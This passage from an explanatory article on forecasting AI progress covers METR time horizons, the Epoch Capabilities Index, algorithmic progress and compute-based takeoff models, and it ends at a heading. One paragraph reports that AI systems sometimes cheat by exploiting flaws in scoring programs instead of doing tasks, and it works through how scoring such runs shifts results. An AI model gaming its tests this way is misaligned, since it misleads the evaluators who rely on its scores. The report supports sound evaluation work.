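| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
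| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The older AI systems' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The AI systems themselves had not changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not retested the AI systems from before 2023.

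Adding more long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its horizon to 2.3 times. But AI systems were improving faster than METR could add tasks, and in February METR (2026) called the new suite nearly saturated. That month, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". To find the length at which an AI system fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest ones. The apparent acceleration might therefore have been real or a statistical artefact.

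On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its *regularization*, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. The penalty has the most influence where data are sparse, which in this suite is on the longest tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* says the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours, well within the range METR considers reliable.

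Cheating creates a further problem. AI systems sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and may change their scores. In June, its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated such runs, and METR did not consider them robust. An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose an AI system makes ten attempts at four-hour tasks, of which five succeed honestly, three fail and two involve cheating. With Opus 4.5's slope, there are three possible horizons:

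| Treatment of the two runs | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 4 hours |
| Leave them out | 62.5% | About 10 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 17 hours |

When an AI system cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure may underrate a system that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the system with work it did not do. Leaving it out assumes that the system would have done as well on such attempts as on the others.

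### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, updates METR's time horizon plot. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

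A working week is well above the old 16-hour ceiling. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is less striking, because in January METR had calculated a shorter one of 89 days for the period since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks and perhaps different periods, so they don't show that progress has slowed, but they give no sign of a further speed-up either.

It is harder to measure how long people take on longer tasks. Even in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. If ten people each spent 40 hours on one task, METR would have to pay for 400 hours of professional work. People also failed about half their attempts at the original suite's longer tasks. A horizon of a week therefore probably relies on estimated times much more than a horizon of an hour does.

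METR also tested AI systems on work that requires judgement. In one exercise, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both skills matter for automating AI research, since researchers have to decide what is worth measuring and whether an argument is good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

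The two exercises cover only a small part of judgement, and how much we can learn from the first depends on how often METR's staff would find a human colleague's design useful. Still, the results fit METR's earlier finding that AI systems perform substantially worse when people assess the whole piece of work than when an automatic test scores it. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

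### How errors in the human times affect the trend

If the people METR hired were all half as fast as a typical expert, every task length and every horizon would be twice what it should be. But the doubling time would stay the same, because the line on the logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any individual horizon because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the AI systems' horizons together.

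*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by including uncertainty in the times humans took to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, which makes sense because people who failed would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded.

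Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more serious. Suppose a task that METR lists at t minutes really takes t^1.1 minutes, so that METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but increasingly too short for longer ones. A task listed at 8 hours would then take nearly 15, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 3.3 months (3.6/1.1). This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that bias without more data from METR.

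When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 AI systems on METR's own tasks. Engineers had estimated the task times for SWE-bench Verified, and they underestimated the easiest tasks the most. This made the weaker AI systems look worse than they were, and progress look faster.

### From a working week to a working year

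The table is calculated from a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, in November 2026, assuming steady growth. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, so an AI system would reach a one-year horizon after about 5.6 doublings (2^5.6 ≈ 50).

| Doubling time | 167 hours (a working month) | 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |

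The original paper estimated a doubling time of seven months. Using that rate instead of the faster one delays the projected date for a one-year (2,000-hour) horizon by about 19 months, a bigger change than most errors in the starting point would cause. For instance, if the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter than 40 hours, the faster trend would reach 2,000 hours about four months later. Requiring 80% reliability would add seven to nine months at the faster rate, if the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter.

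*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates more carefully to estimate when AI will reach horizons of a working day, week, month and year. It leaves out AI systems with horizons above 16 hours and repeats the fit 10,000 times, each time on a different random selection of the remaining systems. The resulting range reflects how much the dates depend on which systems are included. It doesn't include uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks, so the true range is wider.

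In an earlier forecast, made in 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. They also extrapolated the faster 2024–2025 trend, which gave 2027, but had little confidence in this trend because it was based on only seven AI systems. If the November figures are right, the faster trend has been more accurate so far.

### Is growth faster than exponential?

Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is *superexponential*, and the horizon can become infinite on a finite date. Hyperbolic growth is one example. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for AI systems from early 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential curve fitted much better than the other two.

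The trend has since become steeper. In METR's January figures, the doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Growth may be speeding up continuously, or it may have moved to a faster, steady rate around 2024. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI progress, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, areas that companies have targeted and where answers are easy to check. This concentration fits a one-time boost from reinforcement learning, which might fade once companies have made the easiest gains. The 3.6-month figure also fits a steady rate better than continuous acceleration.

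A gradual acceleration would be hard to detect. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. After 10.8 months, the horizon would have grown about 10.4-fold, compared with 8-fold under steady growth. That 30% difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in most individual horizons, but the long-run forecasts diverge widely. The accelerating trend reaches 2,000 hours (about one working year) after 16 months instead of 20, and becomes infinite after 36 months, because 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36. If each doubling took 10% *longer* than the last, the horizon would take almost 26 months to reach 2,000 hours and would never become infinite.

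Kwa and colleagues expected automated AI research and more training on long tasks to speed up the trend, if anything, while limits on computing power could slow it down. Later doublings in task length may require less improvement in ability than earlier ones, since someone who can run a six-month project can probably run a year-long one without learning much more. But longer projects may also require more judgement, and nobody knows how much more.

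*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that we have no scale on which each unit represents the same gain in ability, as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Horizons grow exponentially when measured in hours and linearly when measured in doublings. Neither measure shows that going from one hour to two is as big an improvement as going from one month to two. We can still extrapolate the horizon itself, but claiming that AI's *ability* is growing exponentially requires a further assumption about how much ability each doubling adds.

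### Can any finite horizon mean full automation?

Kwa and colleagues note that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. The horizon is the task length at which an AI system's success rate falls to 50%, and the rate might never fall that low for a system that does at least as well as people on tasks of every length. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so a forecaster who assumes it must choose a finite horizon long enough to count as automation.

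Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon for their forecast. Many new employees take about a month to become useful, so an AI system with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. They also cite an argument that AI that outperforms most experts who have a month to work could write large applications and make new scientific discoveries. But they restrict their forecast to software tasks and do not equate reaching that horizon with AGI.

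An AI system with a year-long horizon on METR's tasks would still be far from handling real work of that length. It would fail at half of the year-long tasks, even though they would come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Timothy Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that AI systems did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at similar rates on the more and less messy tasks, which suggests that messiness delays automation more than it prevents it, although none of the tasks was as messy as the hardest real work.

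If the messiness of real work only shortened horizons tenfold, it would add 3.3 doublings, or a year at the November rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which suggests a gap of about that size at 50% success. Naam argues from such data that the gap is also widening, in which case a fixed correction would be too small. A correction of this kind also can't account for work that METR's main tasks leave out. An AI system could finish a year-long programming project and still be unable to design an evaluation that METR's researchers want to use, so the researchers would still have to decide what to build.

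## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

METR dealt with saturation by building a single set of tasks that range in length from seconds to days. Another approach is to link existing benchmarks. An AI system that scores nearly 100% on an old benchmark may score 20% on a newer one, and a chain of such overlaps can be used to compare systems that never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this. Google DeepMind funded the work. Epoch AI applies the method to new results and publishes the scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

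### Estimating capability and difficulty together

The method resembles one from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each AI system has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

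| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. So ARC-AGI better separates systems of similar capability, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

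Three real scores published by Epoch AI show how the linking works. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 nano scored 8% and GPT-5 mini 19%. GPT-5 mini also scored 78% on a mock mathematics contest. Suppose these were the only scores we had, and that both benchmarks had a slope of 0.2. Rearranging the equation gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Mini is about 7 points below FrontierMath's difficulty and nano is about 12 points below it, so mini is about 5 points more capable. Mini is also 6.3 points above the contest's difficulty. Nano must then be about 1.4 points above the contest's difficulty and should score 57% on it, though it has not taken the contest.

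Three scores are too few to estimate the slopes. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, for 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. These cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs, but there are several times as many scores as unknowns. The model has about 255 unknowns, one for each system and two for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each system. It includes a system only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable the system is.

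The scores alone do not determine the scale. If we doubled every slope and halved every distance between systems and benchmarks, the equation would predict the same scores. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else relative to those two.

### The record so far

The table lists some systems that had the highest score when they came out, based on data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

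| AI system | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | (fixed) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

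Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting systems with and without reasoning, the ability to work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning systems rises by 14 points a year from September 2024, and the line for the others rises by 6.

Extending the faster line to 3 December 2026 gives 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175 for the next record. That interval spans about eight months of progress. No new system beat Claude Fable 5 in the two months after its release, but this isn't much evidence of a slowdown, since o1 had held the record for more than three months.

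### Testing for a change of pace

Separate lines fitted to reasoning systems and to other systems will differ in slope for many reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a test for a change of pace that uses only dates and scores, not the type of system. Epoch took the 17 systems that set records between December 2021 and December 2025 and, for each of 5,000 possible dates, fitted two straight lines that met at that date. In the best fit, the pace changed on 8 April 2024, and scores rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

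Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using two standard measures, AIC and BIC, that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured two lines, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1 on the AIC. Epoch then repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. The second slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the first in 90% of the resamples, and the date of the change ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore fairly strong, but its size and timing are uncertain.

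Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning systems, but the first of these came out in September 2024, after that whole range of dates. The test requires the two lines to meet, which may explain the mismatch. Under that rule, a sudden jump in September 2024 followed by faster growth would look like a change that began months earlier. In the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning systems starts almost 5 points above the other line, and the two would cross in February 2024 if extended backwards.

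Epoch did not test a smooth, continuing acceleration against the two lines. But the rate after the break was 15.5 points a year in the data to December 2025 and 14 in the later analysis, so progress in released systems does not seem to have kept accelerating. (Anthropic's internal index, which includes unreleased systems, grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).)

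Ho and colleagues had already tried a similar test on simulated data. When they doubled the speed of progress, the test usually detected the change within two or three months. When progress stayed steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that progress has doubled in speed, a positive result should raise her probability only to about 40%, even if the test never misses a real doubling. On the real data, the test found a 1.95-fold speed-up from April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold.

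One of the measures Epoch AI examined, an index built from WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. In WeirdML V2, AI systems get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which might explain the result. But the data included only about a year from before reasoning systems, so the test could easily have missed a change.

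### Why old scores change

Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so a new result can change the score of a system that nobody has retested. In the earlier example, suppose GPT-5 nano scored 70% on the mock contest instead of the expected 57%. It would be about 2 points behind mini based on the contest alone, compared with 5 based on FrontierMath. The fitted gap would fall between these, and the benchmarks' estimated difficulties would change too.

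These are the scores of four systems in the two editions:

| AI system | Data to December 2025 | Data of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | 146.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 in the first edition and slightly behind in the second. The earlier analysis also included more systems from before 2023, though Epoch found that adding them hardly changed the rankings.

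New benchmarks are especially likely to cause revisions. Most systems score close to zero on a very hard benchmark, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the fit overestimate its difficulty. The estimate improves once some systems reach middling scores. Question writers asking about a future ECI value should therefore specify which edition of the index will settle the question, particularly if the threshold is within a point or two of the expected score.

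### What open-weight systems add

Old open-weight systems are easy to run on new benchmarks, which adds links between old and new tests. Researchers also often know these systems' size and training data, so they can estimate training computation with a common rule, 6 × parameters × tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. An Epoch commenter explained under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that such figures are much scarcer for closed systems.

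The index also gives a way to measure how far open-weight systems lag behind closed ones. We take the score of a leading open-weight system, find the first closed system that scored higher, and count the time between their releases. The September 2026 data give these lags:

| Open-weight system | ECI | First closed system ahead of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | o1 (December 2024) | 1 month |
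| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | o3 (April 2025) | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4 months |

Kimi K3 was also 5.2 points below the record when it came out. Closed systems gain 14 points a year, so that gap is a lag of just over four months. Kimi K3's score is uncertain, and the lag would be seven months at the bottom of its 90% interval and less than three months at the top.

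The lag also depends on the date of measurement. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight system appears, so by 1 September Kimi K3's lag had grown from four months to six. In August, the AI Futures Project cited an ECI gap of about seven months for Chinese systems, which include most of the leading open-weight ones. That figure is compatible with the table because it covers a different group and may not have been measured at a release date.

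All these lags may be underestimates. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight systems tune their systems to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do, in which case those systems would be less capable than their scores suggest.

### Algorithmic progress

AI systems improve partly because companies use more computation to train them and partly because the same computation produces a better system. Researchers measure the second effect, algorithmic progress, by how much the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. Ho and colleagues estimated it from

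C = k ln F + b

Here F is the training computation, k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they needed systems that shared a training recipe but differed in computation, so they used Meta's open-weight LLaMA systems, which came in three families of four sizes each. Given k, they calculated b for every other system with a known F and measured how fast b rose among the most capable systems.

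The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in computation needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x | 2–10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x | 1–10x |
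| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x | 7–50x |

A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. If computation contributes less to capability, better algorithms must account for more of the observed progress, so b rises faster. Each gain in b also replaces more computation, because matching it with computation alone would take more. Both effects are in the exponent, so a modest disagreement about k changes the estimate from 4x to 20x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

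The estimate also depends on which systems we follow. The 6x figure follows the most capable systems at each date. Following the systems with the highest b, which may be small but very efficient, gives a central estimate of 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. Ho and colleagues left out systems trained on the outputs of other AI systems, because their training computation understates the total computation that went into them. They also assumed that k is the same at every scale. If a new algorithm saves a larger share of computation in a huge training run than in a small one, there is no single yearly rate.

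If algorithmic efficiency improves 4x a year, better algorithms take 20 months to match the effect of a tenfold increase in computation, compared with nine months at 20x a year. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model uses the same kind of relationship, treating ECI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The group points out that defining effective compute requires some measure of capability, because greater efficiency means reaching the same capability with less computation. Any distortion in the index therefore also distorts estimates of effective compute.

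### What the index measures

An ECI score, such as 160, is meaningful only relative to other scores. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the S-shaped curve in the equation. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another, and a change in the trend's slope might then shrink or disappear. The 2024 speed-up is more believable because METR's time horizons, which use a different scale, also began growing faster that year.

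When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported in November. Naam objects that extending METR's trend with ECI scores greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. This conversion doesn't answer his objection, because both measures are based on benchmarks and may miss the same difficulties.

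The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Some scores come from company announcements, which may leave out bad results, and companies use different harnesses. Epoch reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It leaves out benchmarks that rank systems by head-to-head votes, since the equation needs scores between 0 and 1. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it twice the weight in the original method, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

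A single number also hides uneven skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini systems did better than predicted on GeoBench. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Still, one number predicts most scores fairly well. It explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a system might have a mathematics index of 160 and a general one of 155.

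Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single difficulty rating suits both. A "human level" line on the ECI chart would therefore be too high for some skills and too low for others. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent reconstruction, adds human results and replaces the single capability with four skills.

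## Forecasting from computing power

Benchmark trends show how fast AI systems are improving, but not how much better they must get to reach a milestone such as doing all office work. One family of forecasting models measures that gap in computation. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system that reaches the milestone, projects how much the largest training runs will use each year, and finds the year when the projection reaches the estimate.

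The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. An interactive forecasting model from Epoch AI shows the usual structure. Its four parts are the requirement, algorithmic progress, investment in training, and the cost and availability of hardware. The requirement is the target, and the other three determine the supply:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

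Suppose that each year companies spend 2.5 times as much on the largest training run, a dollar buys 1.5 times as many calculations, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each calculation. Effective compute then grows about 11-fold a year (2.5 × 1.5 × 3).

### A worked example

Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a milestone needs 10³¹ with today's algorithms. That is 20,000 times as much. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the wait is ln(20,000) / ln(15), or 3.7 years. The table gives the wait in years for other assumptions. The 3.6x column is the growth that forecasters expected in the early 2020s, and the 10.7x column is what Epoch AI's data later showed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

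| Requirement | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year | 15x a year | 30x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP | 7.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 13.1 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 16.7 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 6.3 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so even very large errors in the requirement change it relatively little. If the requirement is a thousand times too low, the forecast is about two and a half years too early at growth of 15x a year, and more than five years too early at 3.6x. Forecasters therefore had more reason to argue about the requirement in 2020 than they do now, provided that growth stays fast.

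### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate the requirement is by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) using the algorithms of 2020. For most of her estimates she used this formula:

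training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation that the AI system performs for each second of its experience. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K × P^α is the number of examples the system needs to learn from, with α at about 0.8. H, the *effective horizon*, is the number of seconds of experience each example takes. It is short if the system can learn from predicting the next word, and long if it has to finish a months-long project to find out whether its plan was good.

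In existing neural networks F and P grow together, so a system twice as large needs 2 × 2^0.8, or about 3.5, times as much computation to train. The requirement is also proportional to H, so lengthening the horizon from a minute to a year multiplies it by about 500,000. Cotra considered anything from a second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The formula's median ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on H.

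She split the formula into three cases by horizon and added three other comparisons with biology.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Takes roughly 1,000 times the computation a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Each example takes seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | The system has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
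| Neural network, medium horizon | Each example takes hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Each example takes months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Takes about as much computation as animal brains performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | Takes more than evolution did | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements, and she gave reasons for them. For example, she thought evolution's computation would very probably be enough. She estimated that our ancestors' nervous systems performed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP every second, which is more than the whole training run of AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the first jellyfish. She also reasoned that if an affordable training run could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. So she put the chance that AlphaStar's 10²³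 FLOP would be enough at about zero, and partly discounted amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Cotra estimated dates by projecting spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040. She published the code for the computing requirement and a spreadsheet for the dates, with conservative and aggressive settings alongside her best guess.

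### The Full Takeoff Model

Cotra's calculation leaves out the help that AI systems might give to AI research before they reach the milestone. Tom Davidson included it in the Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023. He kept Cotra's distribution for the requirement, with a small adjustment, but let partly capable AI systems speed up research on chips and algorithms and enlarge the economy that pays for training.

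How much this matters depends on when AI starts to help. Davidson considered when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the change within a year. His best guess was that 20% automation takes 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms and full automation takes 10³⁶. That is 10,000 times as much, though he thought any multiple from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

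The evidence for that gap is thin. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, or about 90,000 times as much computation. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points. Davidson extrapolated from this, "heroically" as he put it, to 120 more points for a brain ten times as large, which suggests a gap of only about 100 times as much computation.

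At each time step, the forecasting model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can do. If AI does a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so research output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. Under Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit output, this could raise the factor to as much as 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks would multiply output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters would multiply it by 4 to 64. The extra research then improves chips and algorithms, which increases effective compute at the next step.

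### How research becomes progress

To convert research into better algorithms or chips, Davidson used a *semi-endogenous growth* model, which economists developed to explain productivity. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) writes the equation for software as

Ṡ / S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is algorithmic efficiency, and Ṡ is how fast it is rising, so the left side is its growth rate. I is spending on research, and θ sets how productive that research is. The exponent λ determines how much extra spending helps. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling spending only doubles the growth rate, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ is positive if people find the easy ideas first, so that progress gets harder as S rises. The equation for hardware has the same form, with FLOP per dollar in place of S.

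If φ is positive and spending stays flat, growth slows. Growth stays steady only if I^λ rises as fast as S^φ, in which case efficiency grows λ/φ times as fast as spending. Davidson fitted this ratio to historical data and got about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. If software research spending grows at 25% a year, algorithmic efficiency grows at 31% and doubles about every 2.2 years.

The ratio matters even more once AI systems do the research. Suppose the amount of research they do is proportional to S, because more efficient algorithms let a company run more AI systems on the same chips. Replacing I with S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ − φ), so progress speeds up if λ is greater than φ and gradually slows if λ is smaller. Davidson's ratio of 1.25 is just above the dividing line of 1, and it depends on an estimate of past spending that he called shaky. Researchers also need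 computation to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips could hold back progress even with unlimited AI labour.

### What the Full Takeoff Model predicts

Without AI automation, a simple version of the calculation gives eight years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks. The full equations include more bottlenecks and give twelve years. Adding AI automation cuts this to five years.

Davidson also ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations, which gave a median of about three years. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than with biological anchors. The 10th percentile was 2029 and the 90th was 2100 or later. When he centred the requirement on 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median date moved to 2033.

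Counterintuitively, a wider gap makes full automation arrive earlier if the computing power it requires stays the same. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP if the gap is 10,000, and at 10³⁰ FLOP if the gap is a million. Companies reach 10³⁰ FLOP sooner, so AI starts speeding up research sooner. Takeoff is slower with the wider gap, but it begins much earlier.

### Adding the rest of the economy

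Davidson had to assume how quickly investors would increase their spending once they noticed what AI could do. *GATE* instead calculates investment within its forecasting model. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital to maximize the long-run value of people's consumption. The planner invests in automation ahead of time if it is going to pay off.

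By default, GATE's planner knows exactly how much computation is needed for automation, while real investors know much less. Users can add uncertainty about that amount, which tends to reduce investment. They can also have the planner ignore some of the benefits of research to society. Without these settings, GATE is better suited to showing what an economy could do than to predicting what companies will do.

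In GATE, more computation automates nothing new below a threshold. Above it, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do all of them. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much computation as the threshold, and almost no tasks are automated at the threshold, each tenfold increase automates about a quarter of tasks. AI systems can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when they run. In one of GATE's examples, a hundred times more computation at that stage has the same effect as ten times more in training.

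GATE also includes reasons why growth might slow:

- The cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. A new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production.
- About 30% of the existing stock of computing hardware becomes worn out or obsolete each year.
- Research gets less effective near physical limits. If the best possible algorithms are 10,000 times as efficient as today's, the same research effort produces half the growth rate after a hundredfold gain, which is halfway there on a logarithmic scale.

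With GATE's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. Users can change the settings on a public website.

### How new data moved 2040 to 2030

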